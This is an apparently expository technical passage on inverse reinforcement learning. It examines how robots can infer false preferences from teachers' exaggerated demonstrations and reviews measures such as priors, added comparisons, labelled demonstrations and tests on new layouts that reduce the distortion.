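Two models agree about demonstrators for whom blue is neutral. Both say that they go straight two-thirds of the time and take the detour one-third of the time. They disagree about demonstrators who prize blue:

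| If blue is prized | Straight | Detour | Laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly. The probability it gives to all nine demonstrations is

(2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ = 64/19,683

while Model 2 gives them

(2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683

So Model 1 predicts the behaviour four times as well. To infer rewards, a robot applies Bayes' rule with equal initial belief in the two possibilities. Going straight proves that blue is neutral and making laps proves that it is prized, under either model. Only the three detours are ambiguous. Model 1 gives each reward a probability of 1/2 after a detour. Model 2 gives 1/3 to neutral and 2/3 to prized, which is exactly how the three detours divide. The probabilities that the models assign to the true rewards are therefore

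Model 1: (1/2)³ = 1/8 ≈ 0.125

Model 2: (1/3) · (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

The worse predictor is better at inference. (The published proof has (2/3)³ in the last product, an apparent slip, since that value would reverse the result.)

The example relies on the robot starting with even odds when six of the nine demonstrators prize blue. If the robot started with the correct odds of two to one under Model 1 but kept even odds under Model 2, both models would give 1/3 and 2/3 after a detour, and the two inferences would be tied under the tables above. Model 2's mistake about behaviour happens to cancel the robot's mistake about how common each reward is. In the coloured-tile data, every reward function appears equally often and the robot starts with equal belief in each, so this cancellation can't explain why the pragmatic robot did badly.

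A model that predicts demonstrations better can still be worse at inferring the reward from them. Predictive accuracy depends on every detail of the behaviour, including details that are the same under every reward, but inference depends only on how the probability of a path differs between rewards. Suppose demonstrators make a loop 80% of the time whatever blue is worth, and cross blue 90% of the time if it is harmless and 10% if it is dangerous. One model has the loops right but puts the crossings at 60% and 40%. Another has the crossings right but puts the loops at only 1%. Per demonstration, the first model predicts behaviour about 19 times as well (as a geometric average). Starting from even odds, however, after somebody crosses blue it gives only a 60% probability that blue is harmless, while the second gives 90%.

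A model of teaching could easily have this fault. Loops are the clearest difference between teachers and doers in the grid data, so a model that predicts loops fits the data much better. The better fit helps a robot only if the model also correctly matches loops to rewards.

This is consistent with the bound by Hong and colleagues, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. A better model lowers the maximum possible error, but the actual error can still rise as long as it stays within that limit. Designers who choose the model of a teacher that best predicts demonstrations may therefore not get the most accurate reward estimates.

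### Errors the experiments could not reveal

None of these experiments tested for a false preference, and the design of each would have hidden one. Nobody seems to have published the same tests without the design restrictions.

The first restriction is the list of possible rewards. The robots built by Milli and Dragan considered only 0 and −2 for each colour, and the human observers could answer only "safe" or "dangerous", so neither could conclude that orange had a positive reward. The published tests all resemble the first case in the example above with the two lists of weights, where the teacher helped a literal robot that considered 0 and −2. The same teacher badly misled a literal robot that considered 0 and 2.

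In the IRL test, Ho and colleagues barred positive weights on everything except the goal, which turns any overestimate for a safe colour into a perfect score. The blue-tile grid shows how much that can matter. A doer goes straight to the goal ten times, and a teacher takes the detour eight times out of ten. The true weight is 0, the precision is 1, and a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 1 keeps the estimates finite:

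| Assumed penalty per step | Demonstrator | Estimate, any weight allowed | Estimate, no positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doer | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | Teacher | 1.69 | 0 |
| 0 | Doer | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| 0 | Teacher | 0.43 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 per step, the doer's demonstrations give the better estimate when any weight is allowed. Banning positive weights reverses the result and makes the teacher's lesson look flawless. With no step penalty, the teacher's lesson gives the better estimate whether or not positive weights are allowed, because the learner can't explain why the doer always took the short path and wrongly infers that the doer was avoiding blue.

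Steps carried no penalty in the coloured-tile experiment, so the total error might well have been smaller for teachers than for doers even without the constraint, although the algorithm would probably have assigned some positive value to safe colours. The published result doesn't show that literal IRL handles teaching well when emphasis reduces the demonstrator's reward.

Counting only the most probable guess misses another kind of error. In the earlier example, where the robots choose between weights of 0 and 2, both guess 2 after a detour, although the literal robot is far more certain, and both guess 0 after a direct path. They therefore score the same on Milli and Dragan's measure, at 93% correct with doers and 55% with teachers. But if they acted on their average estimates after a detour, the literal robot would circle on blue and the pragmatic one would finish the task.

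No robot in these tests used its inferred reward to plan on a new grid. The tests measured distances between weights and the accuracy of guesses, so a policy that circles forever would not have lowered any score.

The results are also not fully independent, because the IRL test, the experiment with human observers and the robot comparison all reuse demonstrations by the same 58 people on one small grid. If that grid happens to make literal reading easy, it does so in all three.

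The tests could detect mistakes about which colours are dangerous. A literal learner risks making such mistakes because it draws too weak a conclusion when a teacher avoids something, as with the grass and the pavement. The literal robot still did well. These experiments are a good reason to read demonstrations literally when a designer knows in advance that only the goal can be valuable.

### Later evidence

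No direct replication or rebuttal of Milli and Dragan's experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026, though one may exist. The most relevant study with people is an earlier cooking experiment, whose results favor reading demonstrations as teaching instead. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that participants completed the task more successfully with the robot that expected teaching than with the one that used standard IRL, and that they broadly preferred the robot that expected teaching.

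Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she had been "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If participants did behave similarly, the pragmatic robot gained by making better use of much the same behaviour, which it failed to do with the coloured tiles.

Differences between the two tasks could explain this. The cooking robot had to start helping after a few ingredients, so inferring too little could spoil the dish. The grid robots answered only after the whole demonstration, when a literal reader had had time to catch up. People working with the cooking robot could also watch it respond, while the Mechanical Turk teachers never saw the robot they were teaching. The paper calls its results strong evidence in one place and very preliminary in another, so it can't settle the question.

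Studies with artificial teachers also favour reading demonstrations as teaching. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) reports substantial improvements over standard learning from demonstrations when the tutor teaches and the learner expects it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their guarantee for players who each respond optimally to the other. These results agree with the theorem, in which a teacher paired with a pragmatic robot also does best. They don't show what happens when a person teaches in some other way.

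Boltzmann choice, the standard model of someone who is doing a task rather than teaching it, isn't always a safe default either. In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, one demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward because a better one was too far away for it to consider. A robot that assumed Boltzmann choice inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better. The demonstrator wasn't teaching, but the robot made the same kind of mistake as one that takes a teacher's detour for a preference.

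*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a similar question about a different assumption, the options the robot thinks a person had. Some errors in this assumption do little harm. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of the truth because the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their real reward. The paper suggests that designers might deliberately err towards the less harmful kinds. The argument for literal reading has the same form, and in both cases the designer has to know which errors are mild for the task.

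A designer can also choose a reading between the two. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a setting λ to Bayesian IRL for how confident the learner is that its demonstrations are informative. At λ = 0, the learner reads them literally. As λ rises, the learner more strongly favours rewards for which the demonstration would be both good behaviour and a good lesson. A low λ limits the damage if the person was only doing the task. But choosing λ by how well it predicts people's demonstrations would face the problem of the nine observations.

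## What reduces the distortion without a model of the teacher?

A pragmatic learner needs a model of how people teach, and designers rarely have the data to build one. Several simpler measures reduce the distortion without such a model. The blue-tile example illustrates what each measure fixes and its drawbacks. The teacher takes the detour in eight of ten lessons, the true weight on blue is 0, and the literal estimate is 1.80.

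### Limits and priors on the weights

Each step loses 1 point, so a robot can't gain by circling on blue tiles if each is worth less than that. A designer who caps blue's weight at 0.9 rules out endless circling, whatever the teacher does. The robot may still walk two extra steps to cross three blue tiles, because the tiles earn 2.7 points and the extra steps lose only 2. The cap would also prevent the robot from learning blue's true value if that value were 2 points.

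Limiting one weight can also shift the error elsewhere. If the designer bars positive weights on blue but leaves the weight on the wall beside one of the tiles unlimited, the estimate assigns all 5.4 points to that stretch of wall. Even if the designer limits every feature's weight, the noise term can still absorb the misfit unless the designer also fixes the precision β in advance.

However, a very low precision can be a useful warning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* estimates the weights and the precision together for this reason. If the precision is low under every reward the robot considers, it can conclude that none explains the person's behavior. Without a cap, a weight of 1.80 on blue explains the lessons perfectly, so there is no warning. The paper acknowledges this weakness, which gets worse as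 the set of possible rewards grows.

A prior can discourage large weights without forbidding them. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) used a Laplace prior to estimate how players in a game valued 19 features of shape and colour. This prior gives a weight w a probability density proportional to exp(−λ|w|), which favours explanations that use few features. With their setting of λ = 1, the estimate for blue is still 1.73. But the prior does remove by-products. When one of the three blue tiles lies beside a wall, the prior reduces the wall's weight from 0.54 to 0.

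Reducing the estimated reward for blue to 0 would take a λ of about 23, or ten times that for a hundred lessons with the same share of detours. A prior that strong would also erase a real preference for blue if it produced the same trips.

Neural reward models also need this kind of restraint. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, note that the maximum-entropy loss has no lower bound, so they couldn't train that model until the loss settled. Instead, they fixed the number of training rounds in advance. They also warn that when a system learns from demonstrations first and other feedback later, strong regularisation (a penalty that works like a prior) can make it lose information that only the demonstrations contained.

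### Adding comparisons

A designer can show the teacher the direct path and the detour and ask which one the robot should take. Suppose the teacher answers ten times and always picks the direct path. Under the Boltzmann rule, each answer counts exactly like a demonstration that chose between the same two paths. The learner now has 8 choices of the detour out of 20:

3w − 4 = ln(8/12) ≈ −0.41, so w ≈ 1.20

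Ten unanimous answers have removed only a third of the error, because the learner still reads the lessons as choices made for their reward. Bringing the estimate to 0 would take about 435 such answers. With the estimate at 1.20, the robot no longer circles if it discounts rewards by 5% per step, but it still circles if it discounts them by 1%.

The learner can instead assume a lower precision for the lessons than for the answers. With the precision of the answers fixed at 1, the estimates are:

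| Precision of the lessons | Lessons alone | Lessons and ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.26 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 0.26 |

Lowering the precision makes the estimate worse when the lessons are the only evidence, but better when there is other evidence too. If the precision falls below about 0.05, however, the combined estimate becomes negative. The answers show only that three blue tiles aren't worth four extra steps, which would also be true if blue were dangerous.

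A better question compares two equally long paths, one over blue, and lets the teacher say that they are equally good. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) allows such answers and has a setting for how heavily they count. Ten such answers alone would give the correct reward weight of 0 for blue. Combined with the lessons, they give 1.1 if answers and lessons are counted equally, and 0.1 if each answer counts ten times. The designer has to decide how far to trust each source, because the lessons fit a false preference well.

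In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measure the precision instead of guessing it. They give people a known reward, ask for demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop the robot, and fit a separate precision to each type of feedback. In their grid-world simulations, a learner that estimated the precision from five responses to each of four known rewards did nearly as well as one given the true precision. They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people choose very noisily.

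Teaching complicates this calibration. If the teacher takes the detour 80% of the time when the known weight of blue is 0, the best-fitting precision is again 0. This removes the false preference, but also everything else the lessons conveyed. But a teacher who realises that the robot already knows the reward may do the task without trying to teach, and the designer would then set the precision too high for real lessons.

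When two sources conflict, another option is to stay uncertain about the reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, note that multiplying the two likelihoods can give a meaningless result if the model behind one of them is wrong. Their method starts with a reward learned from each source. It simulates trips by agents that follow one reward or the other, mixes the trips in random proportions, and fits a reward to each mixture. They prove that a planner using the Boltzmann rule does no worse with any of the resulting rewards than with the worse of the original two.

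They also describe a more cautious version that can take the weight of each feature from either source. In their cooking example, one reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. Cake and toast need dough, while pasta needs the flour itself. A robot using the first method makes dough. A robot using the cautious version leaves the flour alone until it learns more, because both strong preferences might be mistakes. A robot that was equally cautious about a weight of 1.80 on blue would avoid some mistakes but would get less done before somebody answered its questions.

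Brown and colleagues train on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, learns a reward that ranks each good demonstration above the system's own behaviour and agrees with people's comparisons. On four simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander and a walking robot, with 16 runs per setting, it clearly outperformed the usual procedure of learning from demonstrations first and then fine-tuning with comparisons. No mixture of feedback was best on all four tasks, and good demonstrations alone did best on two.

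All the feedback in the LEOPARD experiments was synthetic, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so none were exaggerated. With a human teacher, the ranking rule could do harm, because once the system found the direct path, LEOPARD would rank the teacher's detour above it. LEOPARD also accepts rankings among demonstrations, so a teacher could correct this by supplying an ordinary trip and ranking it first.

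### Asking what the emphasis meant

A teacher can usually explain a detour in a sentence. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to use such explanations when people compare two options. In the main task, a person chooses between two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight, then says which mushroom is better on each feature and describes the features that mattered. If the description mentions only colour and shape, the learner infers that weight was irrelevant. It then creates extra training examples in which the two mushrooms swap weights and the preference stays the same.

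With simulated answers, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a learner that knew only which mushroom was chosen. The advantage was largest when few features mattered. The method also did better on a flight-booking task with real people's descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the full method again learned best.

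People who described what mattered did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, and did not take significantly longer. People who rated each feature without describing what mattered did find the task harder and took longer. This is a little odd, because the group that wrote descriptions also answered the same feature questions. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

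*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 measurements of the scene are relevant. Training penalizes the learner whenever a change in an irrelevant measurement changes the reward. In simulation, a learner that received the instruction without these marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

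Deleting the irrelevant measurements worked poorly when the language model chose them, probably because it sometimes deleted something useful. The penalty was less sensitive to such mistakes. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, it reduced the reward lost from choosing the wrong path by 45% when the language model marked the irrelevant measurements and by 59% when the marks were perfect.

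If an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. It included the right clarification 76% of the time. In a teaching demonstration, this comparison would pick out exactly the part the teacher exaggerated. But the clarified commands in these tests all told the robot to stay close to something or away from it, so a detour over blue tiles would probably become "Stay close to the blue tiles", a preference the teacher doesn't have.

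Marking features as relevant or irrelevant therefore isn't enough. If a teacher says "I went that way to show you that blue is safe", either method would probably mark blue as relevant because the teacher mentioned it, leaving the learner free to reward it. The designer has to ask a more specific question, such as whether the robot should go out of its way for blue when nobody is watching. If the answer is no, a limit of 0 on that weight is justified. The learner must also stop treating the lesson as a sacrifice of reward, or it will attribute the lost points to the wall.

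The robot also has to connect the teacher's words to something it can measure. Sumers and colleagues tested how much this matters when one person teaches another. A learner had eight seconds per round to collect objects whose value depended on colour and shape. After each round, a teacher who could see the values either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Only half of the teachers could also see the colours and shapes on the learner's screen.

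| Teaching | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

These are average final scores for 164 pairs. People who played alone averaged 59, so chat barely helped when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher shared the learner's view, but they conveyed less detail. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn that circles were good. Only those who received chat from a teacher with the same view weighted the best combination of colour and shape properly.

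A person talking to a robot is often in the position of the teacher who sees only the values, because the robot's sensors may not distinguish what the person calls blue. Sumers and colleagues suggest demonstrating first and then giving specific verbal corrections. That order also suits exaggerated lessons, because the teacher can comment on a detour the robot has already recorded.

### Asking people to perform, to show, or both

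A designer can also try to prevent the exaggeration by asking people to do the task as they would for themselves, without mentioning helping the robot understand. Changing the instructions takes little effort, and in the grid experiments by Ho and colleagues it changed people's behaviour considerably.

People don't always exaggerate when they teach. In the game used by Sumers and colleagues, most of the teachers who gave demonstrations simply played for the highest score, although their own points didn't count. Their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people who saw the values and played alone. The eight-second limit may have left little time to exaggerate, and the best moves were already informative. A designer should therefore record the instructions and also check whether the teachers exaggerated.

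If nobody teaches, the robot loses the information that made literal learners more accurate on teaching demonstrations. In the earlier comparison of doers and teachers, the estimated weight for blue after ten direct trips was −0.25. Blue tiles are harmless, so even this slight aversion could matter in a building with a long blue corridor.

Collecting both kinds of demonstration keeps this information, but only if the learner knows which is which. Pooling ten ordinary direct trips with the ten lessons gives 1.20 again, because an ordinary trip counts the same as an answer that favours the direct path. With labels, the designer can use the ordinary trips to estimate the sizes of the weights and the lessons only to rule out dangers. The ordinary trips then give an estimate of −0.25, but the lessons rule out a negative weight, so the final estimate is 0. Using the lessons this way relies on a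 crude assumption about teachers, which fails for one who walks through mud to show how bad it is. Collecting both kinds also takes more of the demonstrators' time.

### Treating a reward as evidence about one place

Even after these precautions, some false weights will remain, and the robot can be cautious about using them in a new place. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed a method for this for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her reward has no sensible value for it. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants, and assumes only that it works well where she tested it:

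P(written reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β · true reward of the resulting behaviour in the test area)

The test area had no lava, so rewards that penalise lava explain her choice as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot keeps all of them and plans for the worst case among them. In simulated grids where lava covered 5% of the new area, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors' readings had always matched during design but then differed for lava.

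The method carries over fairly directly to demonstrations, because one of its approximations already treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations in the test area. It would help with features that always appeared together in a lesson. If every blue tile lay beside a wall, the value could belong to the tiles or the wall, so a cautious robot would not collect blue tiles in an open room.

The method doesn't help when the lesson clearly singles out blue. It assumes that behaviour in the original setting was good by the true reward, but a teacher's detour is not good by that reward. The lowest weight that makes the detour the best path is 4/3. A robot that plans with that weight still gains a third of a point for each step on blue, and circles if it discounts future reward by 1% per step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model doesn't cover systematic errors by the designer.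 A designer could treat the presence of a pupil as part of the original setting, but that would require a model of teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot cautious enough to avoid everything unfamiliar will also avoid something valuable, such as a pot of gold. Their planner also needs a reference point for judging outcomes, and the average feature counts from the original setting worked best. For a robot trained on teaching demonstrations, those counts would include the exaggeration, so the robot would tend to reproduce it when uncertain.

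Demonstrations in several environments provide a better check. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites results showing that, under certain conditions, observing experts in environments that work differently can identify the reward up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) suggests using several environments because most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities in a single environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that people designed separately for different environments.

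A designer could fit a separate reward to each layout and compare them. Suppose the detour over three blue tiles takes two, four or six extra steps, and the teacher takes it 80% of the time regardless:

| Extra steps | Weight fitted to the lessons | Detours expected at a weight of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 97% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 80% |
| 6 | 2.46 | 35% |

The fitted weight rises with the length of the detour. A real preference would give roughly the same weight each time, so the rise suggests that the teacher had another reason for taking the detour. The pattern will be weaker if teachers take longer detours less often.

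### Testing on new layouts

Before using the robot, a designer can test it where the emphasised feature is present but should make no difference. The simplest test uses pairs of layouts that are identical except that the blue tiles in one are white in the other. If blue is neutral, the robot should take equally good paths in both. One pair should have a blue strip next to the goal and no tight time limit, because a tight limit could hide the circling.

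A series of detours of increasing length can measure a smaller error. With three blue tiles, a robot that gives blue a weight of 1.80 accepts detours of two and four extra steps but refuses six. At 1.20 it accepts only two, and at 0.26 it accepts none, so a three-tile layout would miss an error that small. A strip of twelve blue tiles that adds two steps would reveal any weight above about 0.17. For an exaggerated safety margin, the equivalent is a series of gradually narrower corridors, with a longer route available.

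Hwang and colleagues use a quicker check that requires no planning. They add random noise to the measurements that shouldn't matter and record how much the learned reward varies. The check can show that the reward depends on blue, but not whether the dependence is large enough to change the robot's path.

Both tests require someone to know which features are irrelevant. The designer can ask the demonstrators, or have them complete the new layouts when they aren't teaching and compare their paths with the robot's. The new layouts should separate features that occurred together in the lessons, with some walls away from blue tiles and some blue tiles away from walls. Otherwise, a robot that has learned a positive reward for walls could pass every test in which the blue tiles are in the open.
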